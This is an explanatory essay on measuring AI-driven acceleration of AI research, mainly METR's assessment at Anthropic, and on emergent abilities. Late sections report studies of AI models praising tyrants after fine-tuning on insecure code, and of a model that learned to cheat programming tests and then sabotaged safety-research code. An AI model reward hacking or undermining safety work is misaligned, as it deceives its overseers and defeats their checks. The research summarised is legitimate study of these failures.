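Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. In the simplest model, the product of the last two is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. If AI does only part of the work, that product will usually be lower, and *r* has to be higher to compensate.

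Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of *r*. The published estimates of both rates are rough. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort as a whole triples every year, an estimate that software efficiency also triples gives *r* = 1, the threshold between a slowdown and an explosion. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year for large models gives about 0.8, and a recent estimate of tenfold, which covers more than the main stage of training, gives 2.1. These values fall on both sides of the threshold mostly because of disagreement over how fast software has improved.

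Older studies do not settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of the history of software, including a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that improvements do not make further improvements easy enough to sustain acceleration without another feedback loop, such as AI that does research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents came out, they estimate the actual figure at around 9 per cent. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 per cent per point and fourfold at 15 per cent. They call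 their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the gain per point seems to have been rising, so the estimate does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would, without any help from AI, improve software at a steady rate g₀. If each gain in capability causes a further gain *s* times its size, the loop adds *s* times the actual growth rate, *g*. So in the long run

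g = g₀ + sg, which gives g = g₀/(1 − s)

At *s* = 0.5 progress settles at twice the old speed, and at *s* = 0.8 at five times. Once *s* reaches 1, progress never settles at a steady speed, and above 1 the acceleration sustains itself. The estimates of 9 and 15 per cent imply an *s* of about 0.6, so progress would eventually be two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI. AI would contribute more to progress in such a laboratory than all the new people and chips combined, but progress would still slow down if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

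### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a laboratory's progress so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

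METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it seems that not all of them agreed.

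METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval depends on METR's method being sensible. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

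When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is probably measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the gap would reflect how companies prepare for the tests more than how fast their models are improving. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is probably well below twofold.

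Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models are included. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that one of them, Claude Mythos, was a single large step and that the pace has otherwise not changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

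METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute was still growing, so these data cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if compute stopped growing.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If the 80 per cent is a share of the added speed, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold estimate. Bot Mutiny adds that factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. This weakens the simplest account, in which each model speeds up work on the next. The acceleration could still have become a feedback loop later, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time.

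METR itself gives several reasons the figure could be wrong, according to Infobae. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on ordinary work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look fast.

METR's finding is somewhat more credible because it exceeded what the people involved had expected, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

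### What the laboratories count

Laboratories and their staff have published much larger numbers than 1.9. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. gentic.news also reports a test of making code run faster, in which Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with threefold for the older Claude Opus 4. Such results are easy to check almost perfectly, by testing whether the program runs faster and gives the same answer. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in this sort of work, and the test is weaker evidence about the parts of research where nobody can tell for months whether an idea was any good.

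The largest figures come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

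A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. A simpler explanation is that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which software developers did real tasks with and without AI tools. The developers took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed that AI was making them faster. METR also found that an AI agent's code on some of these tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed review by a person. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people probably still misjudge their own speed.

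Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

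Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. If an agent writes all her code without taking any of her time, she can spend the whole day on the rest and finish twice as many projects, using twice as much code. She would have no use for eight times as much. So if Anthropic's staff really use eight times as much code of the same quality, they must have found ways to replace some of their thinking with code, for example by trying ten versions of an idea instead of reasoning about which one is best.

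The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality. A reader who replied to Kwa said that his team can now test many more product ideas in code, but finds good ones about as often as before. When code takes almost no effort to write, people will also write it for less important purposes. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own, says that others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

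### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR writes that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers go faster. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

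Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons make sense if the speed-up is real. But the redactions mean that everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR had to rely on data that Anthropic supplied.

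Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result because it was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. But it did not exaggerate in its August risk report, where it had a good opportunity to do so. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

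### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic wrote its August 2026 report to assess the risks of its models, including the risk that they automate AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low". In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger who read all 186 pages thought the company gave this rating with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best test tasks had become too easy to show differences between the newest models.

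The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the same document that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would have assumed a lower figure.

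In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted by thezvi that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

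METR (2026) had already disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and framing. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much research could speed up before AI did all of it.

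OpenAI defines its levels differently. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A model can reach High by being useful to people who remain in charge, so a High rating is evidence that AI speeds up research but provides almost no evidence about whether the acceleration sustains itself.

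Even the fivefold speed-up at the Critical level would not show that, because a loop with *s* = 0.8 produces the same speed-up in the long run and would still slow down without new chips and staff. Thresholds based on speed measure something different from what Good asked about, but they are still sensible for safety. A company that makes five years of progress in one has a fifth of the time to notice problems, whatever caused the speed-up.

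### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining one

METR's twofold estimate is consistent with a loop in which *s* is about 0.5, well below the threshold. It is also consistent with a stronger loop that has only just started, because both kinds take time to reach their full effect. A single comparison of the pace before and after October 2025 is not enough to tell them apart. Several years of data would help. So would data from a laboratory that stopped adding chips and staff while its models kept improving, but no leading company is likely to do this.

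METR looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. People who expect the stronger loop can cite this finding, but Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in the conclusion. The absence of a bottleneck also would not be enough to produce the stronger loop. In the simplest model, progress at *r* = 0.7 slows without any bottleneck because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

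thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation also has to cross a change in the kind of work that AI does. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. If choosing what to work on stays with people, their time becomes the scarce input and the loop weakens as everything else speeds up. If AI learns to do that too, the loop could strengthen quite suddenly. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

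Anthropic has drawn a timeline of how its work has changed, from people writing code by hand, through chatbots and coding agents, to today's agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", models build and train their successors.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask them for figures on how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they split their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. If that analysis gives only another speed-up figure,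 it will help check METR's estimate but leave the strength of the feedback loop about as uncertain as before.

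## Abilities that nobody programmed

Automating research might give a laboratory better models sooner, but its staff would still have to find out what each model can do. Developers discover many abilities only by testing a model after training. Long before anyone had finished building a computer, people argued about whether a machine can have an ability that its makers did not give it. They have often disagreed because they meant different things by "give".

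### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Her Note G, reprinted on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, contains the best-known objection to the idea that a machine could be original. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

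This claim is narrower than it sounds. Lovelace thought people had to supply the engine's method, but she expected it to produce results that nobody knew. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the Moon's motion. The calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of the numbers, and they disagreed on whether fourteen were positive or negative. Lovelace explained that the engine would remove errors of calculation, and that nobody had to work out a formula beforehand as long as somebody knew the series of operations. She also thought that putting mathematics into a form the engine could use might lead to a new understanding of the subject.

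Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made two points in reply to Lovelace, both of which she could have accepted. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He also thought people believe machines cannot surprise anyone because they falsely assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, someone can know all the rules of draughts without knowing who will win from a given position.

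Turing's other answer to Lovelace is harder to reconcile with her view. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it with rewards and punishments. The programmer would write the rules for learning, and experience would change the less basic rules, an arrangement he likened to the Constitution of the United States. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. A teacher can order such a machine to learn a task without knowing how to do it, so people no longer supply the method. In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. Turing had taught one child machine a few things but did not consider the experiment really successful.

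### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

By the end of the decade there was a program to argue about. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play draughts, or checkers, and described the work in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which came out in July 1959. His program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

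score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each *f* measured a feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each *w* was the weight the program gave that feature. (The program counted the pieces separately.) Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, of which 27 were simple and the rest were combinations. The program, not Samuel, set the weights, by playing against a copy of itself. After each move it compared its earlier score for the position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and it changed the weights to bring the two closer. It also replaced unhelpful features with others from the list.

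After eight or ten hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. The weights it gave to features of the game had changed in ways he did not plan. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that something the program had counted as good now counted as bad. It became strong in the middle of the game but never learned conventional openings, and after those 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. In 1965 the world champion beat it in all four games they played by mail.

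Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought programs like this refuted the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that draughts programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He considered both their tactics and their weighting of strategy original, and concluded that the programs had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

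Wiener argued mainly that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but may need longer to do so than the machine needs to act, so their criticism comes too late. He compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about his body's position. An owner can have a working off switch and not know when to use it, which is also the weakness in Marcus's point that people can still switch off today's systems. Wiener's other examples involve machines that follow goals too literally. A bottle factory set to maximum production can bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

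Samuel published a reply in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing "which has not been put in". He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

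Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments dated 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he described Wiener's later concern as almost paranoid and his fears as "largely unjustified". He also criticised Wiener for underestimating computers in 1952 by treating some difficult tasks as impossible. Wiener's mistake suggests that even experts can misjudge what computers will do, so 1981 was rather early to conclude that the danger had passed.

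Samuel was right about purpose, at least for his own program. He fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and the program could not change it. He explained that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. But this also supports Wiener's war-game example, because a machine that takes its goal from people and finds its own methods will pursue a badly stated goal more effectively as it learns.

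"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means the program's play followed from its code and experience, but in that sense it is true of any machine, however surprising or dangerous. If it means the programmer knew what would come out, or could have written it down, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because he put in the 38 features but did not know the weights.

Wiener went too far in treating defeat at draughts as a loss of control. Samuel could stop the program whenever he liked, and he could restore earlier settings by hand if the learning went wrong. Wiener's argument about time still holds because it does not require the machine to have a will or any originality, and the bottle factory has neither.

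### Unprogrammed, unintended and unforeseen

An ability is *unprogrammed* if nobody wrote it into the system as instructions, *unintended* if the designers did not aim for it when they built or trained the system, and *unforeseen* if they did not predict it before it appeared. Samuel's program learned the weights that it used to play well, so its skill was unprogrammed. The skill was still intended, because Samuel designed the learning method to produce it.

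All learned abilities are unprogrammed, so knowing that an ability is unprogrammed barely helps anyone judge whether to worry about it. It is more informative to know whether the developers foresaw the ability and whether they wanted it, and neither implies the other. A company that trains a model to repair software may foresee that the model will also get better at attacking software, without wanting it to. A team may also work toward a result for years and still be surprised when it arrives.

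In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a famous and surprising move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It placed move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, which went against convention, and commentators first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human expert playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

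No one programmed or predicted the move, but DeepMind had intended the ability behind it, since the project aimed at playing Go better than people do. As with Deep Blue, people can expect such a program to win without foreseeing its moves. The estimate of one in ten thousand was the chance that a human would play the move, so it describes human habits more than anything special about machines. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo rated about as improbable, and went on to win.

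GPT-2's ability to translate French is a closer match for an unintended ability. OpenAI trained this language model in 2019 to predict the next word in about 40 gigabytes of web text, after deliberately removing pages that were not in English. When the researchers showed it a few pairs of French and English sentences and then a new one in French, it produced a rough English translation. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, while the best systems that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. The team wrote that even this result surprised them.

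The model had some examples of translation to learn from, though. The researchers searched the training text and found about 10 megabytes of French, including English sentences that quoted a French phrase and explained it. Predicting the next word of such a sentence involves some translation. The researchers had not intended the model to translate, but they tested whether it could, so they must have considered it possible.

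Cases like this are easy to exaggerate. In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI system had picked up Bengali although nobody had trained it to know the language. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, pointed out that Google's own description of its model PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of the training data, or about 200 million of 780 billion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one). Google replied that it had trained the model to complete text in Bengali but not to translate. But *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster, 2023) reports more than 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages in PaLM's training data. Nobody had put them there to teach translation, but in smaller versions of the model, removing the bilingual text made translation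 considerably worse.

Before accepting that an ability was unintended, we should ask what the training data contained and what the developers rewarded, not just whether anyone listed the ability as a goal. Developers cannot read all of the hundreds of billions of tokens they train a model on, so they may unknowingly teach it something.

### Sudden abilities in larger models

An ability is easier to plan for if it grows slowly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which abilities seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero even as the computing power used to train them grew by several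 orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion weights did much better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but needed about five times as much computing power before their scores jumped.

Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design but used several times as much computing power, later scored above chance. This showed that people were wrong to conclude from GPT-3's scores that more training would never help.

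Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put the jumps down to the way researchers had marked the tests. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

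p¹⁰

The last column below gives the number of fully correct answers that a model should get on a test of 200 questions.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 70% | 3% | 6 |
| 80% | 11% | 21 |
| 90% | 35% | 70 |
| 95% | 60% | 120 |

The model improves a great deal when its accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but its test score hardly changes. When accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the score rises from 11 to 60. If each new model is larger than the last and gains a few points of accuracy per token, a graph of the scores will look flat for a long time and then rise sharply, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the models.

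Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation in several ways. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of all or nothing, most of the suddenness disappeared. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models scored slightly above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two kinds of marking, one of them all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough measure, they also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

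The word "mirage" in their title is too strong, however. If a program gets only nine of the ten digits in a bank account number right, the payment does not arrive. The all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the user here, and the program's usefulness does rise suddenly, even though the underlying skill grew gradually. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict marking of long answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. The metric objection explains many of the jumps, but it does not show that the people who were surprised could have predicted them, because they may have had only the strict scores.

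It also does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The threshold was still there on the tests they checked with smoother scoring.

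### How far anyone can predict a jump

Developers can predict a model's loss accurately. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. The task was to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly everything right.

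Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 30 per cent, it gets the question right when the other three options have 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but wrong when one of them has 40. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale, and those probabilities are much less regular.

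Some jumps in ability can be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues took models that still scored at chance on a task and trained them further on it. The ability then appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would, and the team could use the results to predict at what scale it would appear without the extra training. They could forecast this up to four times the computing power of the models they had. That range is useful to a laboratory planning its next model, but it is small compared with the several orders of magnitude over which GPT-3's arithmetic scores had been flat.

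The broadest check of whether performance at particular tasks changes predictably with scale is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025). It reviewed earlier data and found that performance followed a predictable line in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

By 2026, researchers had good forecasts of average progress, a convincing explanation for many of the jumps in ability, and only short-range or unreliable forecasts for single abilities. All these methods depend on existing tests. A laboratory can use them to estimate when a model will pass a known chemistry test, but not to predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

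### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most of these studies looked at models that had learned mainly by predicting text. Since 2024, developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This is closer than text prediction to Samuel's method and to Turing's rewards and punishments. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. DeepSeek took its existing language model, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its work in a set format. It did not show the model worked examples of good reasoning.

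During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school pupils rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and the model increasingly went back over steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek published one example in which the model interrupts a calculation to write that it has reached an "aha moment", and presented this as behaviour that nobody had explicitly taught it.

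*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the model DeepSeek started with was already producing passages of self-checking before any reinforcement learning. The paper also identified a flaw in the formula DeepSeek used to update the model. The formula penalised each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so some of the growth in answer length may have been a side effect of the formula rather than a sign of deeper thought. Nobody programmed the self-checking, and DeepSeek did not aim for it directly, but the model had almost certainly learned it from human writing.

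In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Take a test with two problems. The original model solves the first on 20 per cent of its attempts and the second on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. On a single attempt at each, the average score has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving even the harder one is

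1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

and the trained model will solve only one. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and may cost it some of its range.

Other researchers have found exceptions. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of problems. The trained model then succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to apply longer sequences than it had practised, while training on correct worked solutions did not produce this ability.

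The dispute has a parallel in Samuel's program, which could reweight the features on his list but could not invent new ones. He had found no satisfactory way to make it do so, and he had to build the combinations himself. Yue's group sees today's reinforcement learning as mostly reweighting. The experiment with strings suggests that it can also build combinations, and much of what people call a new skill is a combination of old ones. The distinction may also matter less in practice than in theory. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded, so making it reliable gives that person something they did not have before.

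### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it recommended harmful acts, praised tyrants or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was around 6 per cent.

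The team also trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. That copy showed almost none of the wider bad behaviour, so the code alone did not cause it. The behaviour apparently arose because the original examples implied that whoever wrote the code was secretly harming the person they were supposed to help.

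"Emergent" means something different here than it did for Wei and colleagues. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, by training them on bad medical advice, among other things, so it does not require a large model. The effect is also more a change in behavior than a new ability. GPT-4o could already write a tyrant's speech if a novelist asked for one, and the extra training made it more likely to write that way unasked. Such a change can be as dangerous as a new skill, but someone who tests only what a model *can* do will miss it.

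Betley's team, who study how models go wrong, wrote that they had found the effect by accident and had not expected it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later explained part of it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text from morally questionable characters and that increased after the harmful training. Strengthening this pattern artificially produced the bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good replies largely undid the damage.

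One weakness of the original experiment is that nobody would train a commercial model on thousands of deliberately insecure programs. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other situations. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Because the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat, the study does not show how often this happens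 without such intervention.

These results count against Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from them. No one at OpenAI or in Betley's team wanted a model that praised tyrants, and no rule they wrote leads from wanting insecure code to praising tyrants. Samuel could answer that the behavior still came from people, who wrote the millions of pages about villains in the training text. That would be true, but the machine would no longer be reflecting its programmer's intentions.

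### Mythos Preview and its skill at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote in its technical account that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The company said the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

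The company reported a large jump in one test, in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But this is another all-or-nothing test, because an attack usually needs several steps and fails if any one of them does. If an attack had ten independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 59 to 92 per cent would raise the success rate from about 0.5 to about 43 per cent. The underlying improvement may therefore have been more gradual than the jump in scores, though the success rate still matters to people whose browsers are at risk.

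There is also reason to doubt how unintended the skills were. In autumn 2025 Anthropic wrote that a small team had worked to make an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and patching security flaws. The team had deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing advanced exploits. The company had therefore aimed to improve flaw-finding in at least one earlier model, and only the skill at exploiting flaws can credibly be called a by-product. A model can also get a great deal of relevant practice in a skill it was "not explicitly trained" in. A model that learns to program by reinforcement learning spends much of its training working out why code fails, and an attacker has to do much the same.

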